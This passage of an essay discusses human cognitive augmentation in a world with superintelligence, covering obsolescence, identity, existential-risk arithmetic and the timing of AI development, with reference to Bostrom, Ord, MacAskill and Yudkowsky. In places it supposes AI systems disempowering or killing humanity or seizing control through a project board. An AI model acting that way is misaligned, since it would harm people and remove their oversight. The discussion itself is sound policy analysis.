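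The commenter who first asked the question thought it odd to restrict one person's intelligence because others weren't ready for it. It is less odd if that person's growth takes something from the others, and societies already limit what people may do with wealth or weapons for that reason. But the limit would most restrict the people for whom augmentation worked best, and someone would have to enforce it. A person who grew quickly could also agree to hold back from other people's projects, as the machine does, but she could then use her Mind-level abilities only where nobody objected.

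### Yesterday's children

Augmented people could also lose their roles to those augmented after them. *Yesterday's Child* (Sparrow, 2019) considers children whose parents have edited their genes at the embryo stage. If the technology improves every year, children conceived in 2035 will have much better enhancements than those conceived in 2030. Nobody can redo the editing once the embryo has developed, so every edited child eventually becomes out of date, even before birth if progress is very fast.

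Sparrow describes what such a life might be like. Employers would want people for only a few years, until a better cohort arrived. People would meet more and more superiors as they grew older, and people seem to mind being below others more than they enjoy being above them. Parents would always have a reason to delay conceiving, because waiting would give the child better genes. However much they loved their child, the values that had led them to edit its genes would imply that it was inferior to younger children. Sparrow worries most that people would come to see themselves as products, because obsolescence happens to manufactured things.

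Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, called the competition between cohorts an "enhanced rat race". This directly challenges the fourth premise, because people would have to compete for roles with everyone younger as well as with the superintelligence.

Sparrow concedes that much of this is speculation. He takes the assumption of rapid progress from people who consider enhancement an urgent topic and asks what would follow, without predicting such progress himself. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* points out how much of the argument rests on that assumption. Rapid progress is much more plausible if a superintelligence does the research, but it might also end quickly. If the superintelligence found the best available edits in its first year, children born ten years later would have no advantage over the first children to receive those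 edits. Sparrow expects any such limit to be many decades away, but he was thinking about human researchers.

Sparrow also acknowledges that his argument is limited, since people could update or replace other kinds of enhancement. An emulation, for example, could install the same improvements as younger emulations, but it would have to keep doing so to avoid falling behind as an edited child would.

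Danaher replies that people are more likely to become obsolete because of machines than because of one another, and that this is easier to bear. He imagines two factories, one that closes because nobody wants its product any more and one that dismisses half its workers for poor performance. Workers at the first have reason to support each other, while those at the second are likely to become bitter and divided. Since automation makes everyone obsolete for reasons unrelated to personal failings, people would have less cause for shame and more reason to change what they expect of life.

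This may be a good reply to Sparrow, but it counts against augmentation. Unaugmented people are all in the position of the first factory's workers, because none of them can compete with a superintelligence. Once some are augmented, people again have colleagues to compare themselves with, and those who declined augmentation or chose an early version may seem to have only themselves to blame.

Sparrow also answers Danaher's argument from games. Someone who has improved her mind for its own sake may love solving Sudoku puzzles, but she does so knowing that other people are faster. The continued popularity of chess suggests that most players can accept this. Being outperformed is harder to accept in a useful role such as medicine, because a worse doctor can harm patients, who therefore have good reason to prefer a better one.

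### Whether the same person would have the role

Even if an augmented person had a useful role, it would be no help to the one who had lacked it unless they were the same person. Bostrom illustrates the worry with an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs, who might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than he does. To become Haydn, Bloggs would have to lose his memories, his goals and his whole personality, so there would be nothing in it for him. Bostrom thinks augmentation could be different, and that the case for saying the person survives is strongest under seven conditions:

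- The changes add abilities or improve them without taking any away.
- They happen gradually, over a long time.
- The person chooses each step freely and is competent to do so.
- The new abilities still allow the person to use the old ones from time to time.
- The person keeps their memories and many of their basic desires and dispositions.
- Many of their relationships and social ties survive.
- The change makes sense as part of their life story and their idea of themselves.

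Bostrom does not require all seven to hold completely. A baby who becomes an adult gains enormous abilities but loses a few, such as being able to pick up any language without an accent. Adults also remember nothing of their infancy. Yet people think growing up is good for a child, and that being unable to is a misfortune. Bostrom argues that a theory of identity strict enough to imply that augmentation is bad would imply the same about growing up. He also thinks the standard should be no stricter for changes made by technology than for those brought about by emigration or religious conversion.

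The doctor who is only partly augmented easily meets the conditions, because her mind is sharper but she keeps her relationship with her daughter and her sense of humor. The conditions are much harder to meet for someone who has to match a superintelligence. If she thinks a thousand times faster than her daughter, a ten-minute phone call feels like a week to her. She could slow down for each call, but at her usual speed, months would still pass between calls. People who must accept every upgrade to stay employable, as in Sparrow's rat race, are also not choosing each step very freely. So the augmentation that is safest for a person's identity does the least to make that person the machine's equal.

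This conflict would ease if the superintelligence and the people augmenting themselves fastest both held back. People could then take centuries over changes they would otherwise have to make in a decade to compete.

Growing up is also an imperfect comparison, because a baby has made no promises and has no career or marriage to lose. Bostrom discusses a Mr Bloggs whose wife strongly wants him not to become posthuman, and whose commitment to her matters more to him than the benefits. Bostrom treats this as a special case, but it could be common among people whom a superintelligence has made redundant, since their most secure useful roles are those in which somebody wants them in particular. A girl who wants her father to read to her may not want the person he becomes after augmentation, and he would then have given up a role that no machine could fill for a chance at one that machines could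 also fill.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that radical augmentation may end the person it was supposed to improve, even according to a theory many of its supporters hold. These supporters believe that a person is a pattern of information, which could move from a brain to a computer, and radical augmentation changes that pattern. They can answer that a pattern may change gradually and still count as the same one, as it does when a child grows up. But then they need to explain how much change is too much, and there is no agreed answer. Even an aligned superintelligence that understood brains perfectly might be unable to settle this, because people who know every physical fact about a case can disagree about whether it is still the same person.

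Nicholas Agar's objection applies however that question is settled. According to Danaher, Agar worries that some kinds of enhancement would leave behind humanity as people know and value it. In one book he recommends resisting some of the more radical changes. In a later one he favours a "social economy" that keeps a place for humans alongside a digital economy that doesn't. A woman could survive augmentation but lose most of what she had cared about, such as being moved by the songs she grew up with. Bostrom replies to a similar point that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. Many can, but adults who reread the books they loved at six often can't get the old feeling back.

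### The cyborg and the virtual utopia

Danaher treats augmentation as one of two ways to protect people from the automation of life in general. He thinks automating technologies can make people passive, block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, take over people's attention, and manipulate and dominate them. In his Cyborg Utopia, people integrate themselves with technology to remain relevant in the real world. The alternative is the Virtual Utopia described earlier, in which they give up that aim.

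Danaher's doubts about the cyborg option concern its practical and ethical risks, but the option might reduce some of these threats, because people with better minds would understand more of what the machines were doing and would be active rather than passive. But a device inside the brain could also let whoever controls it manipulate people much more effectively than they could through any screen. And if the machines stay ahead, people could keep accepting new implants in the hope of becoming relevant again, without ever succeeding.

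The Virtual Utopia avoids that race. Danaher thinks there are compelling reasons to prefer it, though he acknowledges that it seems at first like giving up. He argues, for instance, that much of what people call real is virtual, and much of what they call virtual is real. A job title or an army rank exists because people agree to recognise it, so it may be no more real than a chess title. This argument is less convincing for a cure for malaria, which works whether or not anyone recognises it.

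The virtual option would leave the outside world as hard to understand as before, and people would depend completely on the machines that ran their virtual worlds. It could still supply some of the useful roles that augmentation promises. A superintelligence can keep a virtual world running without taking part in it, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants from a superintelligence. If a thousand people in such a world wanted to sing together and had agreed to design their own concert hall, they would need someone who understood sound, just as the town with its theatre did.

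## The period of safety before augmentation arrives

People have a better chance of remaining themselves if they change gradually, so anyone considering augmentation has reason to want plenty of time. They may not have it in a world of constant danger, where they might need sharper minds quickly to deal with the next threat. Toby Ord's plan for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020) also puts safety first, but for the more general reason that people do not yet know what future they want.

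### How low the risk has to stay

Ord counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Existential security requires the combined risk of all three to stay low, which is harder than it sounds, because even a small risk adds up if it never falls. If r₁ is the risk in the first century, r₂ the risk in the second, and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is

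(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

When the risks are small, the chance of surviving n centuries is close to e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ), so it depends on the total risk. At a constant 0.1 percent a century, the risks over 1,000 centuries add up to 1, and the chance of surviving them all is about 37 percent. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and halves every century, it is ten times higher at first, but the total never exceeds 2 percent (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). The chance of surviving for all time is then about 98 percent. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the risks add up to a finite total.

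| Risk per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 1,000 centuries | Survive for all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 90% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 99% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| 1%, halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The third row is Ord's own example. He thinks such a decline may be easier to achieve than it looks, because some work done now, such as building institutions that watch for new dangers, would also reduce the risk in every later century.

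The rule about infinite totals matters less in practice, because no civilisation will last for ever. If the risk were 1 percent in the first century, half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third and so on, the total risk would grow without limit, yet the chance of surviving a million centuries would be about 87 percent. A constant risk is also tolerable if it is small enough for the time available. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years is 1 percent.

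People need much less security than this while they decide about augmentation. If they wanted ten centuries to think, a constant risk of 0.1 percent per century would give them a 99 percent chance of getting them. They would need the stricter standard only for whatever they chose to do afterwards.

### How a superintelligence could make people safe

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects an aligned superintelligence to be very good at reducing such risks. It could advise leaders on the likely consequences of decisions that affect the whole world, help rival states avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. It might also get through the dangerous part of technological progress quickly. Ord suggests there may be only a limited number of new technologies that threaten humanity. If so, a superintelligence could identify them and prepare before anyone built them.

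Most of the remaining danger would then come from the superintelligence itself. If there is a 5 percent chance that its makers have got its aims wrong, the chance of a good outcome can't exceed 95 percent, however safe the world becomes later. But humanity would take that risk once rather than every century, unless the system's aims could drift as it modified itself or built successors. Even a small constant chance of drift would eventually add up, like any other constant risk.

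If the superintelligence's aims were right and stayed right, nobody would have to augment themselves in a hurry, because there would be no rival power to keep up with and no emergency that only cleverer people could handle. But people would also lose one of the best reasons to work, which is to protect others. An epidemiologist who has spent twenty years watching for the next pandemic would no longer be protecting anybody. She would surely be glad that children were safe, but she would have to find something else that seemed as important.

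### Deciding what future to want

The most important task left would be to decide what the safety is for. Ord reserves the long reflection for this, and wants it done before people do anything irreversible, such as settling other galaxies. The philosopher William MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, proposes a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a state of society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is one possible version. MacAskill compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. It might include material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and ways of debating that help better arguments win.

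MacAskill thinks that survival alone leaves most of what matters undecided. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he calculates that raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best possible would be as good as removing every threat to survival. This is correct if the chance of survival is already 80 percent, because an 80 percent chance of 12.5 percent has the same expected value as a certain 10 percent.

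The essay *For A Deep Reflection* gives two reasons to expect serious mistakes without such a period. First, if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Second, plausible moral theories disagree completely about some futures. Suppose a civilisation could create a billion people whose lives were only just worth living, each with a welfare of 0.5. Under a theory that adds up everyone's welfare, this is a gain of 500 million. Under a theory that counts only how far each person's welfare is above or below a threshold of 1, it is a loss of 500 million.

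It is less clear that people would have to do the thinking. Early discussions of the long reflection suggested that it might take thousands of years, but *For A Deep Reflection* argues that people working with AI might make more progress in a few years than people alone could in a thousand. A superintelligence would be better than any philosopher at spotting a contradiction or working out what a principle implies. If there are moral facts to discover, it would probably discover them first. If the answer depends on what people want, the superintelligence could predict what they would conclude, but they might still have to reach the conclusion themselves, as with the doctor deciding whether to move near her daughter.

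A commenter on the essay gave a reason for people to stay involved. Any step in an argument may be wrong, so a long chain of reasoning has to be checked against experience. If each of 20 steps is 95 percent reliable, the chance that all are right is only about 36 percent. The commenter wanted people to try things while they reflected, in morality as in any other field. People could be useful in this way even if they were poor philosophers. A town that spent 30 years without private property, or a family whose members had all chosen to live for 300 years, would learn things that are hard to learn by argument. A superintelligence could perhaps simulate such lives instead, but detailed enough simulations would have people living in them.

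This role is real but limited. With eight billion people taking part, hardly anyone's contribution would change the result. The task would also end once people had decided, and better help from the machines would end it sooner. Someone who wanted the reflection to be a lifelong purpose would therefore have reason to want it to go slowly, but that is a bad reason to delay a decision that affects everyone.

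People might also reach conclusions that the makers of their AI advisers chose for them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion, and that the character of these systems will shape how people begin to reflect on big decisions. If a billion people consulted the same adviser, they could mistake its influence for independent agreement.

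The economist Robin Hanson objects to the whole idea. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him as saying that irreversible change is common, because millions of small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and would amount to a world government. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps forever.

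One reply in that discussion was that most of human history was nearly static, so people may be well suited to such a life. That makes Hanson's last worry worse, since people comfortable with a static world have less reason to end it. The better reply is that a society could forbid a short list of irreversible acts, such as claiming other stars, and let everything else change. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the proposal to be exact, and its author agrees that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years while people sat in armchairs.

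Augmentation might have to be on that list. A person can stop taking a drug, but a society in which half the people have become ten times cleverer than the rest could not easily go back, and the cleverer half would have a large say in whether to try. But forbidding augmentation until the debate was over would deny people improvements in thinking that might help them conduct it. A sensible compromise would be to allow changes that people can reverse and let small numbers of volunteers go further.

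### Three orders of events

The plan so far assumes that superintelligence comes first, then safety, then augmentation. Other writers want augmentation to come before superintelligence, or the two to develop together.

| Order | Who has to act | Time needed | Early choices that would be hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, then safety, then augmentation | The builders of the first superintelligence and the governments that can constrain them | Perhaps a few years of very rapid change, then as long as people like | Whose instructions the system follows; who owns resources in space |
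| A halt to AI, then augmented researchers, then aligned superintelligence | Every state able to develop advanced AI, then biotechnologists and volunteers or parents | Years or decades, with the halt in force throughout | A worldwide system of enforcement; changes to the genes of future children |
| People and machines advancing together | A government that takes control of AI research, then the first digital people | Ten years or more for brain emulation, during which AI has to stay under control | How much power that government has; how digital people may copy and change themselves |

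If superintelligence arrives before augmentation, people can take their time over augmentation, but they would first have to make other decisions in a great hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's technological progress in under ten years. It imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

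According to the paper, an aligned superintelligence could solve some of the resulting problems, but some would arise before it existed, and others could be solved only before then. For example, two countries can agree to share power while neither knows which will be ahead, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) explains how an early choice could become permanent. Somebody has to decide whose instructions a superintelligence follows, and the obvious choice is to have it follow the board of the project that builds it. If superintelligent labour soon makes up more than 99 percent of the economy, that board could become something like a world government without anyone having planned it. The board would then also decide who may have augmentation.

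The same essay proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and permanent ones replaced them nine years later. Expiry could also depend on the amount of computation done instead of the number of years passed. That could matter a great deal if some citizens were brain emulations, since a 20-year law would last 20,000 years for someone who thought a thousand times faster than other people.

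Forethought also suggests delaying claims to resources in space and slowing AI development. It admits that each country would be tempted to break such an agreement and leap ahead. It is hopeful mainly because it thinks most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would want to slow a very rapid explosion, since they could lose their own positions if the economy doubled every six months. It also argues that the United States would gain by promising to share power and benefits with China, because 80 percent of a very rich future is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. But a leader who cares more about beating a rival than about wealth might still prefer the 80 percent chance.

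The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* reports a criticism that applies to every plan to put safety first. Making the world almost completely safe would require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and cognitive enhancement, which are the issues people were supposed to discuss once they were safe. Temporary agreements reduce this problem but can't remove it, because the decision to build the first superintelligence can't be temporary.

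Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that governments first shut down the development of advanced AI. A large number of augmented researchers would then have years or decades to work out how to align a superintelligence. Of the several approaches they consider worth heavy investment, they currently find this one the most promising.

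Yudkowsky and Soares think present researchers fail partly because they can't tell when they have failed. Medieval alchemists were sure they were close to making gold, and this must have felt much like being close to a real discovery. In most sciences such mistakes do little harm because experiments eventually correct them, but the first serious mistake with superintelligence could leave no chance to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein would notice their own wishful thinking, so that whenever they expected something to work, it would. They also prefer augmented people to AIs as researchers because augmented people would have ordinary human brains and emotions, and would not need aligning in the same way.

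The usual problem with augmentation is that the augmented person, such as a doctor, may have nothing left to do because a superintelligence can do her job. These researchers would avoid that problem because they would work before a superintelligence existed, when their help would be extremely useful. However, perhaps only a few thousand people would have this job, and it would end when they succeeded. They would also have to accept augmentation before the period of safety, without first seeing how it turned out for others.

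The plan has three main difficulties. The first is time, since a child from a selected embryo takes about two decades to grow up, and treatments for adults may not work. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan can't succeed during a race to build AI. The second is that intelligence may not bring the self-knowledge they are counting on. Many brilliant people have defended a mistaken theory all their lives, and their brilliance helped them do it. The third is that the researchers might seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic, their intelligence increases slowly, and their institution gives them good incentives. But judging the altruism of people much cleverer than oneself is a milder version of the problem the plan is meant to solve.

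The halt could also go wrong. Bostrom lists many ways, including secret programmes, exemptions that push the work into the military, and a powerful enforcement system that becomes totalitarian. Computer hardware might keep improving during the halt, so that AI advances explosively once it ends, or the halt might never end. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who dislike their ideas about augmentation can still join them in stopping AI, and argue about the rest once the danger has passed.

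A variant of this plan would use brain emulations as the researchers. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for readers of Bostrom's earlier book, lists when it would make sense to develop emulation before AI. The case is stronger if people are unlikely to solve the control problem themselves. It is weaker if one worries about a second transition, because the world would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then the arrival of superintelligent AI, and the first might leave it less able to cope with the second. Partial success could also be dangerous, because scientists who understood the brain well but couldn't yet copy a person might use what they knew to build an AI.

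*A path to human autonomy* rejects both a permanent halt and a future in which people are "powerless wards of a mighty AI". It proposes that a government take over the leading AI companies and, for the time being, allow only obedient AI tools. Scientists would use those tools to improve brain-computer interfaces and gene editing, and to create digital people with human values, including emulations. These digital people could improve themselves and use their head start to stay ahead of any rogue AI.

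The essay proposes holding AI back until digital people have a good lead, but that would take a delay several times longer than the one it considers possible. It predicts that a government takeover would delay AI by "a couple of years, maybe even three", but it doesn't expect the first complete scan of a human brain until the mid-2030s, or a working emulation until a couple of years later. Even those dates look optimistic, since the largest brain anyone has completely mapped is a fruit fly's. AI might speed up brain research enough to close the gap, but the same AI would also speed up AI research.

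The author also doubts that any government could be trusted with so much power. A country whose president controlled such a system would remain a democracy only as long as the president wished. Digital people might also edit out whatever slowed them down, such as affection or doubt, until they had nothing human left to protect. If society were already safe, each person could change at a pace that was good for them instead of racing to keep up with machines.

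### Comfortable but unable to grow

In all three orders, augmented people would need energy and matter to run whatever they became. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that they might not get much. It supposes that AI companies continue on their present course and create AI that cares slightly about human welfare. This is weaker than the alignment assumed so far, but the essay considers it likely. Such AI would not want humanity to die out, just as people would presumably not want to exterminate a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if sparing it took almost no resources. It could therefore give people excellent lives with a very small share of the available energy and matter.

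The essay objects that people would only ever get a small share of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. A superintelligence can overcome ignorance, disease and bad design, but it can't create more matter. However long they waited, people who wanted to grow until they equalled the strongest machines couldn't do so, because the resources they needed would belong to somebody else.

However, a sliver of the Sun's energy could be enough for a great deal of augmentation. Forethought notes that the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If the machines took all the rest and left people only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, each of eight billion people would have about 20 megawatts, or roughly a million times the power a human brain uses. Each person could have a vastly larger mind and still be negligible beside the machines. This would largely satisfy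 someone who wanted to understand more mathematics or to live for thousands of years. It would do less for someone who wanted to be needed, because how useful a person is depends on what the machines can do.

The outcome may also be unstable. A commenter pointed out that an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and one that valued them slightly more would share power. Another repeated Yudkowsky's comparison with a billionaire, who could give a stranger a couple of dollars without noticing but doesn't. The author replied that billionaires can't afford to help with every problem of that size, while humanity is a single, conspicuous case. The author also conceded that a stingy AI might let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. By the essay's standard, the future of humanity would still have survived.

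A fully aligned superintelligence would presumably let people have what they needed to grow if, on reflection, they wanted to. It might still have to refuse some of them because matter is limited. If one person's mind filled a galaxy, nobody else could use that galaxy.

The essay concludes that humanity should not create its rival within a decade, and it treats even a thousand years as a short time to wait. The expansion of the universe moves some galaxies out of reach every year, but in *The Precipice* Ord puts the yearly loss at only about one part in five billion, so a thousand-year delay would lose about one part in five million of the reachable universe. The usual objection is that something else might destroy humanity during the wait. The essay answers that nearly all the other dangers also come from people, and that a world able to stop AI for centuries could probably stop those too.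 This is reasonable, but a world that agreed to stop AI could still fail to agree on how to stop another danger.

### What waiting costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is therefore less like playing Russian roulette than like having a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would extend this to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, and the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

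(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's simplest model with time, the best delay in years is

t = (1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, m₀ is the current yearly risk of death (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch (1/1,400), and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows the formula's results for an initial risk of 50 percent.

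| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk remaining at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The delay is longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, people would die waiting for an improvement they might never see, and if it is fast, the work is soon done. In a more detailed model, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore suggests moving fast until such a system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely.

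These results depend on counting only people alive now, and only how long and how well they live. Bostrom says so clearly and does not treat the paper as a policy recommendation. Anyone who also cares about future generations would be horrified to launch with a 19 percent chance of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised to find that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and he adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

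Bostrom shows that people have conflicting interests in delay. A healthy 25-year-old can expect to survive a thirty-year wait for a safer system, but a woman of 80 with heart disease can't. The old, the sick and the very poor have most to gain from haste and least to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an even shorter delay. But people also care about one another, and the woman of 80 may not want to risk her grandchildren's lives to prolong her own.

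The dispute is over the people who would die before superintelligence arrives, about 1.2 billion during a 20-year halt at the present rate. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that superintelligence would not have saved these people, because it would have killed everyone. Since Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain, they might favor waiting even under Bostrom's 97 percent threshold. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely a superintelligence built soon is to be aligned, rather than about the value of a human life.

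Medicine could reduce the number of people who die during a halt. Bostrom gives the example of treatments that, within five years, cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent. A 50-year halt would then involve no more deaths than a halt of less than ten years would now. Biotechnologists who wanted to give augmented researchers enough time might do well to work on slowing ageing before they work on raising intelligence.

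Delaying augmentation does much less harm after an aligned superintelligence arrives, because the superintelligence can cure the sick on its first day. People who lacked a useful role would still go without one, but they would not die waiting. A century of delay is longer than most people live now, but only 7 percent of a 1,400-year life. It would also be easy to wait too long. Bostrom mentions a swimmer who always decides not to get into the cold water just yet. Similarly, a woman with 1,400 years ahead of her could correctly judge every year that next year's method would be a little safer, and keep putting off augmentation.
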